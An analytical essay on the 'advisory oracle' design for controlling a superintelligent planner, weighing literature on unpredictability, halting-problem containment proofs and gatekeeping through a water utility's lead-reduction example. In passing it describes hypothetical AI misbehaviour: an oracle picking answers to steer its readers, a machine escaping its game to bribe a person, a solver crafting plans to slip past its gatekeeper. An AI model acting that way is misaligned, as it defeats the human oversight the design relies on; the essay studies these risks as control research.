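# Controlling a superintelligent problem solver without predicting it: the advisory oracle design

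## The design: what goes in, what comes out and who acts

An advisory oracle is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that only gives advice. People give it a problem, it returns either a list of steps or a refusal, and people decide what to do next. A system much cleverer than its owners could be enormously useful, but nobody has a dependable way to ensure that it would do what they want if it acted on its own. Asking it only for advice seems to keep the usefulness while avoiding most of the danger.

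The design is for superintelligences, systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it does not qualify because that is all it does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher standard. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. According to the paper, even a system that meets this standard would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Physics and the limits of computation would still put some problems beyond it, so the design has to allow for it to return no solution.

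An agent here means a system that selects its outputs for their effects on the world. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2022) turn a similar idea into a test, which a system passes if it would have behaved differently had its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a flow of water fails, because it would stay in the same place whatever the water did. A plumber who wants to stop the water passes, because the plumber would try another valve if this one opened the pipe.

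An oracle is an AI that can affect the world only through the answers it gives. The *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle may or may not be an agent, because the definition limits the system's output channel but not how it chooses what to send. It might choose answers only for their accuracy, or it might act as an agent and choose them for what readers will do after reading them. The two kinds of oracle could look alike from outside for a long time.

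### One question, one plan or refusal

The advisory solver is an oracle that takes three inputs: a problem description, a set of rules and some data. Suppose a water authority wants a plan to reduce the lead in its customers' tap water within five years. The rules limit the budget to 250 million dollars and any service outage to four hours. The data are the authority's pipe maps and water chemistry records.

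With p for the problem description, r for the rules and d for the data, the solver S computes

S(p, r, d) = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) or ⊥

where s₁ to sₙ are the steps of a plan and ⊥ stands for a refusal, which may or may not come with a reason.

Writing the solver as a function means that its output must depend only on these three inputs. The solver therefore keeps no memory of the authority's previous question and does not collect more data partway through. If the maps don't show what half the pipes in the old town are made of, the solver cannot send anyone to dig, but it can make digging the first step of its plan. Someone at the authority then reads that step and decides whether to send a crew.

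A gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether a plan, or a step of it, goes ahead. Different steps may have different gatekeepers. The health regulator might decide whether to dose the water supply with phosphate, which leaves a protective coating inside lead pipes, while an operations manager could decide the order in which streets have their water shut off. Human crews carry out only what the gatekeepers approve.

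The design assumes physical and network isolation. The solver runs on machines that have no outside connection and control no equipment, and its only output is text. The remaining concerns are the text and what people do after reading it.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom sorted possible superintelligences into "castes" in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle only answers questions, so it would respond to the lead problem with a document. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. It would order pipe, hire contractors, adjust the dosing pumps and stop when the lead was down. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. If its standing task were the city's health, it would deal with the lead without being asked and then go on to air quality.

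Bostrom's remaining caste, the tool, fits awkwardly in the series because it is defined by motives rather than reach. A tool is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, suggested a better arrangement that places every system on two axes: how far it acts on a set of preferences, and how much continuing say people have in what it does. The advisory solver is certainly an oracle, and it sits near the top of the oversight axis. It may also be a tool, but its place on the preference axis depends on what it optimises when it writes a plan.

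The advisory solver most closely resembles a genie with a preview, which describes what it is about to do and waits for consent. The water authority might read the same document from either machine, but the genie, once it has consent, does the work itself, while the solver does nothing further. The solver's design develops a suggestion by Bostrom, summarised by Grace, that anyone who plans to confine a genie heavily might do better to deny it access from the start and ask for blueprints instead.

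Bostrom argued that each caste could more or less do the work of the others, and that their order of safety becomes less clear once one counts, for instance, how much depends on a single human operator. He therefore did not conclude that oracles are plainly the safest. If an authority carried out every step its oracle proposed without reading it, the oracle would in effect be a genie with a human workforce. The *Oracle* page of Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, goes further and classifies oracles as a subtype of genie whose task is to answer questions. The difference is partly one of terminology, but the classification makes sense because answering a hard question is also a task, and a system has to do a great deal to complete it.

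### Where the idea came from

By 2008 the proposal was familiar enough for Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, to write of people "reinventing" it. They usually argued that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals. Yudkowsky replied in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that it needs goals to decide how to think, including which information to acquire, which strategies to try and which of countless possible responses to return. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" feels no goal at work, but only because they rely, without noticing, on a well-organised brain, a watch that cost money and a skill learned in infancy.

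The second objection in the same essay has less to do with the machine's internal workings. A friendly AI that acted in the world would manage the consequences of its actions. With an oracle, people of ordinary intelligence direct powers that no person could have invented, and making the oracle care enough about the results to warn them takes further work. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might build an oracle, but objected that doing so brings back most of the hard problems the proposal was supposed to avoid.

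Four years later, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, discussed the idea at length. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes the architecture as a confined AI with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. Precautions are then added in layers. Some limit what the oracle can do or send, for example by resetting it after each run or by restricting its vocabulary to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Others shape its motives. Rewarding good behaviour is a fairly easy way to do this, but it leaves people unsure which motive they have instilled, whereas an explicit goal function is easier to check but much harder to write. The remaining precautions are meant to catch misbehaviour early. People can verify a sample of answers, choosing the sample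 at random only after the oracle has answered, or put the same question to several differently built oracles that cannot communicate with each other.

The companion paper also gives a reason besides confinement to prefer an oracle to an autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acts for them, but they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The specification is far shorter because nobody has to write down a whole moral outlook. This works well for questions with a true answer but less well for plans. Two groups that agree about the chemistry of lead can still disagree about whose street gets new pipes first, and somebody has to put that choice into the rules or leave it to the solver.

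The companion paper calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, though not particularly safe. In the journal article, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded more cautiously that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI "but still remains potentially dangerous". The cautious wording is better, because an oracle that gives a reckless owner a working plan is not obviously safer than an autonomous system that would have refused to carry it out.

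In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the Institute had overlooked a very ordinary kind of software, which he called "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car and has no reason to trick the driver. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions also score well. The data set stays fixed, but the program can recommend collecting more data if that would help.

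With a list of steps in place of A, Karnofsky's tool would be very nearly the advisory solver. Yudkowsky's answer that year, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, relabelled the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which is clumsy but accurate. Karnofsky disliked the association because the oracles in discussions he had seen were either confined hostile minds or minds carefully engineered to want to be helpful, while a tool was supposed to have no wants at all. The disagreement depends on whether calculating can be separated from executing as cleanly in a superintelligence as in a route planner. Karnofsky thought it probably could, but was not highly confident. Yudkowsky's objection about goals applies to the calculating, which tools and agents both do.

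Current work tries to deal with the system's motives during training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier oracle research started from a finished superintelligence and tried to contain it. They propose instead to train the system inside the box so that it is very unlikely to form preferences about the outside world. Their Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and a layer of code around it withholds the estimate when releasing it looks too harmful compared with staying silent. Withholding the estimate is a refusal in the advisory solver's sense. However, the Predictor normally produces a probability, not a plan. For the water authority, it could estimate the chance that a given programme of works would lower the lead levels, but a person or another system would have to propose the programme.

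### No hands, and a person who can say no

Supporters of such designs like that the system cannot carry out its own plans and that a person can always reject them. An error by the solver at first affects only the written plan. The authority can show the plan to an outside engineer, try the phosphate on one district before the whole city gets it, or stop after step six. Karnofsky's user can likewise change a setting and ask for another route, or discard the result.

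Some present-day supporters have in mind something weaker than a superintelligent solver. *Keep The Future Human* defends "tool" AI that is general and powerful yet strictly controllable, but built by combining components that each fall well short of human-level general intelligence. Steve Byrnes does mean a superintelligent solver in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, but he concedes that nobody yet knows how to build and run one safely.

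Human consent also takes time, because somebody has to be there to give it. Grace points out that if people must understand every decision, the process could become very slow, perhaps too slow for supervised systems to compete with autonomous ones. The delay is acceptable in a five-year pipe programme, but it would not be in plenty of other work.

A veto is useful only to the extent that people can judge what they are approving. Grace raised this problem about genies with previews, and it also applies to plans. If the machine is wrong about what people value and has not detected the error, it cannot point out the detail they would have objected to, and any summary short enough to read leaves out most details. The operations manager can strike out step fourteen, but it is harder to know that this is the step to strike. By Vinge's principle, nobody can predict the exact choices of a system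 more capable than themselves in a complicated domain, so the manager has no plan of their own to compare with the machine's.

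## What must be predicted before a system counts as controlled

The operations manager may be unable to predict what the solver will propose. Whether this prevents the authority from controlling the solver depends on what "predict" means, and people who write about controlling advanced AI use such words for at least four different things.

Let q be a question, consisting of a problem description together with its rules and data. S(q) is the solver's output, and W(x) is everything that happens in the world because the output x exists, including whatever people do with it. The target set G is the set of acceptable outcomes. For the water authority, G might contain every future in which lead levels fall, nobody gets ill from the treatment and the money lasts.

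- Exact prediction means knowing, before the solver runs, which x it will return.
- Target-set prediction means knowing that W(S(q)) is in G for every q that people will ask, without knowing S(q) itself.
- Checking means taking an x that already exists and finding out, before anyone acts on it, whether W(x) is in G.
- Bounding means knowing that, for every x the solver could possibly return, W(x) does no more than a certain amount of damage.

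Control does not require exact prediction. An authority that could predict the solver's plan exactly would not need the solver, and it would still not know whether the plan was good, because knowing the plan x is different from knowing its value W(x).

Controlling a system that acts on its own requires target-set prediction, because its output has an effect before anyone sees it. Checking can replace part of this prediction if there is a gap between the output and its use. Bounding can replace another part if some limit holds whatever the output is. For example, if the authority lets crews work only in one district of 900 homes for the first year, a disastrous programme of works can spoil the water of only those homes.

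### The moves are unknown, the winner is not

Vinge's principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up knowing its moves in advance to build a program that played better than they did.

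A reader objected on the same page that a person with enough time could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but the person would be running the program very slowly and would learn the move only at the end. The principle describes a limit on what people can predict without a machine's help. With a superintelligence, the equivalent of working on paper is running a copy, which is safe only if the copy's output can do no harm.

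Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term for the odd state of mind in which, as a program gets more capable, people become less confident of its exact actions and more confident of the final result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with the newer program Stockfish 17. A human opponent cannot guess its moves but can take its victory for granted.

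This looks paradoxical, since the result of a game follows entirely from its moves. Arbital explains it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn a spectator writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue draws its own move at random according to those probabilities. If there are twenty legal moves and the spectator has no idea which Deep Blue will choose, each gets 5 per cent. The spectator's forecast for the next move is then identical for both players, yet they expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found an advantage that the spectator missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The forecasts of single moves leave out what the spectator knows about how each player chooses, and nobody can recover it by working through every continuation in their head.

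An engineer who has to approve a machine cleverer than any person is in the spectator's position and has to rely on target-set prediction. In Arbital's logical terms, the engineer can refer to the machine's future actions only inside quantifiers, in statements such as "whatever it does, the result will be acceptable".

Chess makes target-set prediction look easier than it is, because the spectator knows what Deep Blue is trying to achieve and asks only who will win. Knowing that Deep Blue is strong would be little help in predicting whether a particular bishop would survive. Similarly, the authority might be quite confident that a capable solver's plan would reduce the lead but know very little about the plan's other effects, which G also covers.

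Yudkowsky (2015) described the more general condition in *Cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, though the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the board. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, provided the player stays inside the game. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that instead used its transistors as a radio, got online and paid a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

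In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent's strategies depend on facts that people do not know, so people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky's example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its home. The household would understand a scheme to run river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to it. The strong form could prevent people from checking a plan as well as predicting it, because a gatekeeper who has the plan may understand it no better than the household understands the sketch. However, the household gets only a sketch, without an explanation or a working machine, and seeing an air conditioner cool a room would probably convince it that the design works.

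### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's principle into a short proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defined unpredictability as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know the objectives. The proof runs by contradiction:

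1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This argument is loose as a proof. Line 3 follows only if the person can predict all the decisions, or at least the hard ones, without help. Predicting easy ones is not enough, since anyone can predict what a superintelligent calculator will give for two plus two. With those conditions added, the conclusion is the same as Vinge's principle, which there is little reason to doubt.

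Yampolskiy's paper accepts that people can often predict overall outcomes, much as they predict ordinary physical processes without following each atom, and that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. It still concludes that unpredictability rules out "100% safe AI" forever, although safer AI remains possible. One reason it gives is that countless paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and most of them have bad side effects.

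Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the control problem has no solution. The paper defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Yampolskiy illustrated four kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a request and stops at the gym because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy argued that none of these gives people both safety and control, because a car that follows orders will also follow foolish or malicious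 ones, and a car that acts on its own judgment takes the decision away from the passenger.

Yampolskiy's conclusion does not follow from unpredictability alone. The 2019 proof rules out exact prediction, but control requires only predicting that the outcome will fall within a target set. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could predict the winner without predicting the moves. Yampolskiy therefore needs further premises, and much of the argument depends on two of them.

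One argument is that partial safety does not count when humanity's existence is at stake. This standard requires certainty. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe would fail it, and so would a system with a one-in-two chance, although nobody would be indifferent between them. The stakes are a good reason to demand very low odds, but not to treat all odds above zero as equivalent.

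Yampolskiy also chooses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. That makes sense for someone who hopes to solve the problem, since a solution to the hardest case would cover the easier ones. But if the hardest case has no solution, the easier ones may still have one. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a static tic-tac-toe program, and he leaves the average cases to future work. The advisory solver is an easier case in at least one respect, because it does not rewrite itself between questions. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a formal reason why this matters: a system with unrestricted self-modification cannot also have lasting safety that an algorithm can verify. Yampolskiy would reply that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. He may be right,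 but that concerns what people build after the solver.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out, premise by premise, a related argument from an interview with Yampolskiy. He compares controlling a superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion machine. The most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. A self-modifying system could also store parts of its code outside itself, where no guarantee would cover them. The comparison is too strong, because perpetual motion violates physical law and no known law rules out a century without a catastrophic bug. A bug also matters here only if it takes the outcome outside G. The record of large software projects is still a good reason for pessimism.

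### The halting argument, line by line

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, tried to settle the matter with a theorem about computer programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If a perfect predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to itself, runs forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops otherwise. Either prediction would be wrong. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) points out that more computing power does not remove the contradiction.

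Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result using three short programs. R is the superintelligence's program and D is its input, the state of the world.

- Harm(R, D): return TRUE if running R on D harms humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D): if Harm(R, D) is TRUE, block R; otherwise let it run.
- HaltHarm(T, I): run the program T on the input I; then run HarmHumans().

HarmHumans() does some definite harm in a finite time. T runs in isolation, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if it reaches its second instruction, which happens if and only if T halts on I.

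Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input. Then, given the program HaltHarm and the input (T, I), it returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I, for any T and I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such Harm exists. Control fails too, because it has to call Harm before it can do anything.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must work for all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any program, that D includes every input such a program could take, and that R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that containment is incomputable. They concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero. They note that people open phone apps every day even though nobody can prove that doing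 so will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They object that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Engineers could also, in principle, build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

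Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum made the same reply in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, replacing HarmHumans() with a routine that behaves like a calculator. No method can tell, for every program, whether it will behave like a calculator, because such a method would solve the halting problem, but people still build reliable calculators.

This defeats the claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence. It does not show that a superintelligence is like a calculator, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think it is. A highly intelligent system can plausibly simulate any program, at least if it can store data in its surroundings, and they cite work showing that language models with added memory can already do so. They therefore put the burden on designers to show that their system does not run arbitrary programs in the relevant way. CSER had already answered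 that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle because of this ability. Similarly, being able to run HaltHarm does not make a system likely to run it.

Alfonseca and colleagues also relied on Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox (2024) formalized traits such as being contained or moral, and found that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait.

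The newest version of the argument comes closer to the advisory design because it includes a gatekeeper. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagined an assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. If a program opens it, the gatekeeper can prove the violation by running the program up to that step. But no finite record can show, for every harmless program, that the safe will stay shut. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote.

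A time limit helps because, if only the first million steps count, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for a million steps and observe what it does. But no checker that is always right can be much faster, because someone could write a program that runs the faster checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Programs like that are rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. These results are less reassuring for a superintelligent solver, which might choose its plans to get past the gatekeeper rather than produce them at random.

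A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program, however. Write P for the permitted programs and O for the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. Pérez-Acle proved that a gatekeeper can meet every obligation without admitting anything forbidden if there is a checkable set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Every program outside A can be rejected, including some that are harmless. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, already rejects any program it cannot prove safe. The water authority has an easier task, because sixty dated steps for human crews cannot run forever, and the authority need not accept a plan it cannot follow.

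### Whether alignment avoids the need to predict

Many researchers hope that alignment, which aims to give an AI the right goals, will make it unnecessary to predict the AI's behaviour. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that knowing a system is aligned entails knowing what kinds of outcome it will work towards, which is target-set prediction. They agree that nobody needs to foretell every output. One can know that the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, will bring it closer to winning without knowing what the move is. They call finding a workable method for target-set prediction the prediction problem, and consider it more fundamental than alignment.

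Their opponent says it is enough to know the system's utility function, roughly its ranking of possible outcomes. They consider three things this claim could mean.

A system's utility could be a summary of its behaviour. Rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. On this reading, knowing that an AI does not want to hurt people just means knowing that it tends not to hurt them, so the appeal to utility is circular.

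A system could pick up an unintended preference in training. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. If the robot learned to prefer red ground, it might start painting the floor when given red paint. The engineers cannot tell which preference it has without a way to predict what it will do outside the labyrinth.

Engineers could also build a utility function directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing this function would solve the prediction problem, but they call the idea a technological fantasy. The most promising systems have only the error function that their training minimises, which is little help in predicting what they will do.

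The argument counts against offering good values as a substitute for prediction, but it is a weaker objection to alignment itself. A system can have good goals even if nobody can demonstrate them, although the people who switch it on would be gambling. The circularity also doesn't prevent people from gathering evidence. They can learn what rabbits like by watching some rabbits, then use that to predict what others will do. But a tendency seen in tests may not hold in new conditions, and the evidence that it will hold can be stronger or weaker.

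A reader of Kuhn's shorter restatement, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, similarly objected that nobody knows anything in advance for certain and that most of the alignment community gave up on guarantees some time ago. Kuhn replied that readers should become even more pessimistic once they saw that alignment requires prediction.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that target-set prediction may be impossible even for one particular system. Their argument concerns deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action or belief.

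1. An intelligent system cannot be certain, before it deliberates, what it will conclude.
2. If some algorithm could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent agent is safe, the agent could run that algorithm on itself. It would then know for certain, without deliberating, how it will settle any matter that affects whether outcomes stay in the target set.
3. So no such algorithm can exist.

They defend premise 1 as an intuition, without proof. Until someone has gone through the reasons, doing so could always change their mind. This is compatible with determinism. An outsider who knew enough about a person's brain might work out whether the person will choose pasta or ratatouille, but the calculation would take far more work than the choice. They also think the premise reflects the structure of reasoning, so it would apply to artificial minds as well as human ones.

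Premise 2 depends on three further claims: that the algorithm can predict the deliberations that matter for safety, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself, and that the algorithm is simpler than the system it judges.

Premise 1 is plausible for exact prediction, but it fails for at least some target sets. Suppose a chess program checks every candidate move against the rules before playing it. Anyone who reads that part of the code can be certain that the next move will be legal, and so could the program if it could reason about its own code. Finding out which legal move it will play still takes the whole search. Being certain of legality does not cut the search short, because the move will be legal whatever the search finds. To save the argument, one would have to show that no useful safety property resembles legality. A 5,000-word limit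 on the output does resemble it, although many safety properties clearly do not, since no code can check a plan against a complete list of the ways tap water makes people ill.

To avoid the self-prediction problem, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss stopping the system from running its own safety algorithm or from knowing its own source code. They consider this ad hoc, since nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that cannot learn one fairly simple thing. It is a little less ad hoc for the advisory solver, because people choose its data and need not include its code, though a superintelligence might infer a good deal anyway. Alternatively, the safety algorithm could be more complex than the system but not intelligent, since an intelligent one would need a safety algorithm of its own. Kuhn later left the self-prediction argument out of the restatement as based on intuition and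 inessential to the main point.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that their argument does not cover probabilities. An algorithm that gave only a high probability of safety would let the agent predict its own decisions with high probability, and there is nothing strange about that. People can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they will not have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore rules out at most provably safe AI, which would leave room for most of what engineers ordinarily mean by control. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are still not reassured, because they want any probabilistic method to come with a provable margin of error. Nobody can yet supply one for such systems, and they suspect that an old theorem is an obstacle.

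### What the good regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) covers regulators in general, from airport control towers to the brain. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take its result to mean that anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system (be structurally isomorphic to it). On this reading, a controller for a superintelligence would be about as complex as the superintelligence, and possibly as dangerous.

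The theorem says less than that. Let s be the state of the system and r the regulator's response, which together fix the outcome z. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

as small as possible, which roughly means that the outcomes vary as little as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so that r = h(s) for some function h.

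In any given state, every response that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If it sometimes chose r₁ and sometimes r₂, and these led to different outcomes, then moving some probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. The simplest optimal regulator therefore uses only one response in each state.

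The function h may send many states to a single response, so a relief valve with two positions could count as a "model" of a boiler with millions of states. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the original paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading its author has seen on a mathematics paper, and adds that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state. It then proves that a regulator must build a real internal model if it has to make optimal decisions, receives its information in stages, has to store as little as possible, and can face many different problems depending on the later information. A gatekeeper who only has to keep bad plans out does not need to make optimal decisions, because it can refuse too often.

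Low entropy is also a poor measure of safety. A control tower that made every plane crash the same way would reduce the entropy of outcomes to zero. Conant and Ashby defined a set of good outcomes, which they also called G, but they proved the theorem for entropy. The theorem gives no reason to think that a controller has to match a superintelligence's complexity to keep outcomes inside a target set.

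### A pause before anything happens

Conant and Ashby's distinction between responding to an error and responding to its cause is more useful here. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body generate more heat when the blood cools, but it can act only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin do better because they register cold air before it cools the blood. Regulation that responds to errors always leaves some variation in the outcomes, while regulation that responds to causes can in principle remove it.

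People overseeing an autonomous AI may often be able to respond only after something has started to go wrong. The water authority can respond earlier because it can read the solver's plan before crews carry it out. It has to judge only that plan, and no longer has to know that every plan the solver might write, for every question, would turn out acceptably if carried out. Judging one plan is still hard when nobody on the staff could have written it.

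Target-set prediction for an autonomous system largely means predicting the system itself, including the goals it has learned and how it will behave in conditions it has never met. The results of carrying out an oracle's plan depend instead on pipes, chemistry and crews. If step nine adds phosphate to the water, an engineer can test the dose on a length of old lead pipe without knowing why the solver chose it.

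Somebody still has to make that forecast, because the consequences have not happened yet when the gatekeeper reads the plan. Steps that each look harmless can go wrong in combination, or a step's effect can depend on a fact that the engineers do not know and would not think to test. A five-year plan leaves plenty of time for either to happen. Approving a few steps at a time shortens the period the forecast must cover, and starting with 900 homes limits the harm from a mistake.

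The pause comes too late to prevent the effects of reading the plan. W(x) includes everything that follows from the output's existence, usually starting with somebody reading it. A gatekeeper cannot check the plan without reading it or passing it to another reader, and the plan may change what its reader believes or wants even if the authority rejects every step. The authority therefore has to know before it runs the solver that any output will be safe to read, or else limit what the solver can send.

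## Writing the problem: scope, rules and data

The authority first influences the plan when it writes the solver's three inputs. The problem description sets the task's scope, meaning how far it extends in space and time and how much effort it may take. The rules exclude plans that would solve the problem in unacceptable ways. The data limit what the solver knows about this particular city, so the authority can try to keep something from the solver by leaving it out.

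### A task that can be finished

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope. An order is limited if a bounded amount of effort can complete it within some region and period, and effort after that earns no more credit. The definition covers oracles, including the advisory solver.

"Minimise the lead in tap water" fails the test because there is always more lead to remove. The authority could instead ask for at least 95 per cent of sampled taps to fall below 5 micrograms of lead per litre within five years. A plan that brought those taps down to 2 micrograms would score no better than one that brought them down to 4.

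Uncertainty can make this task open-ended again. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a machine that, when asked to paint all cars pink, might paint everything in the world pink to be sure of covering anything that could count as a car. A solver that maximises its chance of meeting the lead target could likewise keep adding steps to make success more certain. The authority can prevent this by asking for, say, a 90 per cent chance of success and giving no credit for a higher one.

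The same example shows how hard it is to define safe performance. The machine must not choose poisonous paint to save money, run over people who stand near the cars, or build copies of itself that go on painting afterwards. People should also be able to stop it halfway without leaving a mess. The authority can always stop its crews, but if they have already dug up a street, the residents are left with a trench and no water. A better plan would reconnect each street before opening the next.

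Arbital argues that it should be simpler to describe a safe way of doing one task than to describe everything people value. It estimates that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The argument is stronger for tasks that affect few things. A lead programme affects health, roads, household bills and a river, so describing a safe one means describing much of what the city's residents care about.

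Scope also limits where the work happens, not where its effects go. The crews may never leave the authority's network, but the water does.

### The phosphate reaches the river

Suppose the rules cover the budget, the four-hour limit on outages and every drinking-water standard. The solver proposes adding phosphate to the supply, which is much quicker than replacing all the lead pipes. It also reduces lead in the water. In the test plumbing of *Evaluation of Lead Release in a Simulated Lead-Free Premise Plumbing System*, the share of samples with less than 10 micrograms of lead per litre rose from 40 to 77 per cent after researchers added phosphate. The plan meets every written rule, but phosphate is also a nutrient and could pollute the river, which no rule covers.

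Pittsburgh's utility did something similar, adding up to 1.8 milligrams of phosphate per litre while it slowly replaced lead pipes. For *Exploring the Impacts of Full-Scale Distribution System Orthophosphate Corrosion Control Implementation*, Spencer-Williams, Balangoda and colleagues (2022) sampled five urban streams every month before and after the utility began adding phosphate. Average phosphorus in the streams rose significantly, probably because treated water was leaking from old mains. The mix of microbes changed too, but cyanobacteria, which can form harmful blooms, did not increase. There was also a shift in which nutrients limited growth in the streams, but it reversed within a year. The damage seems to have been modest, and a rule against any extra phosphorus would have blocked a plan that many people would accept.

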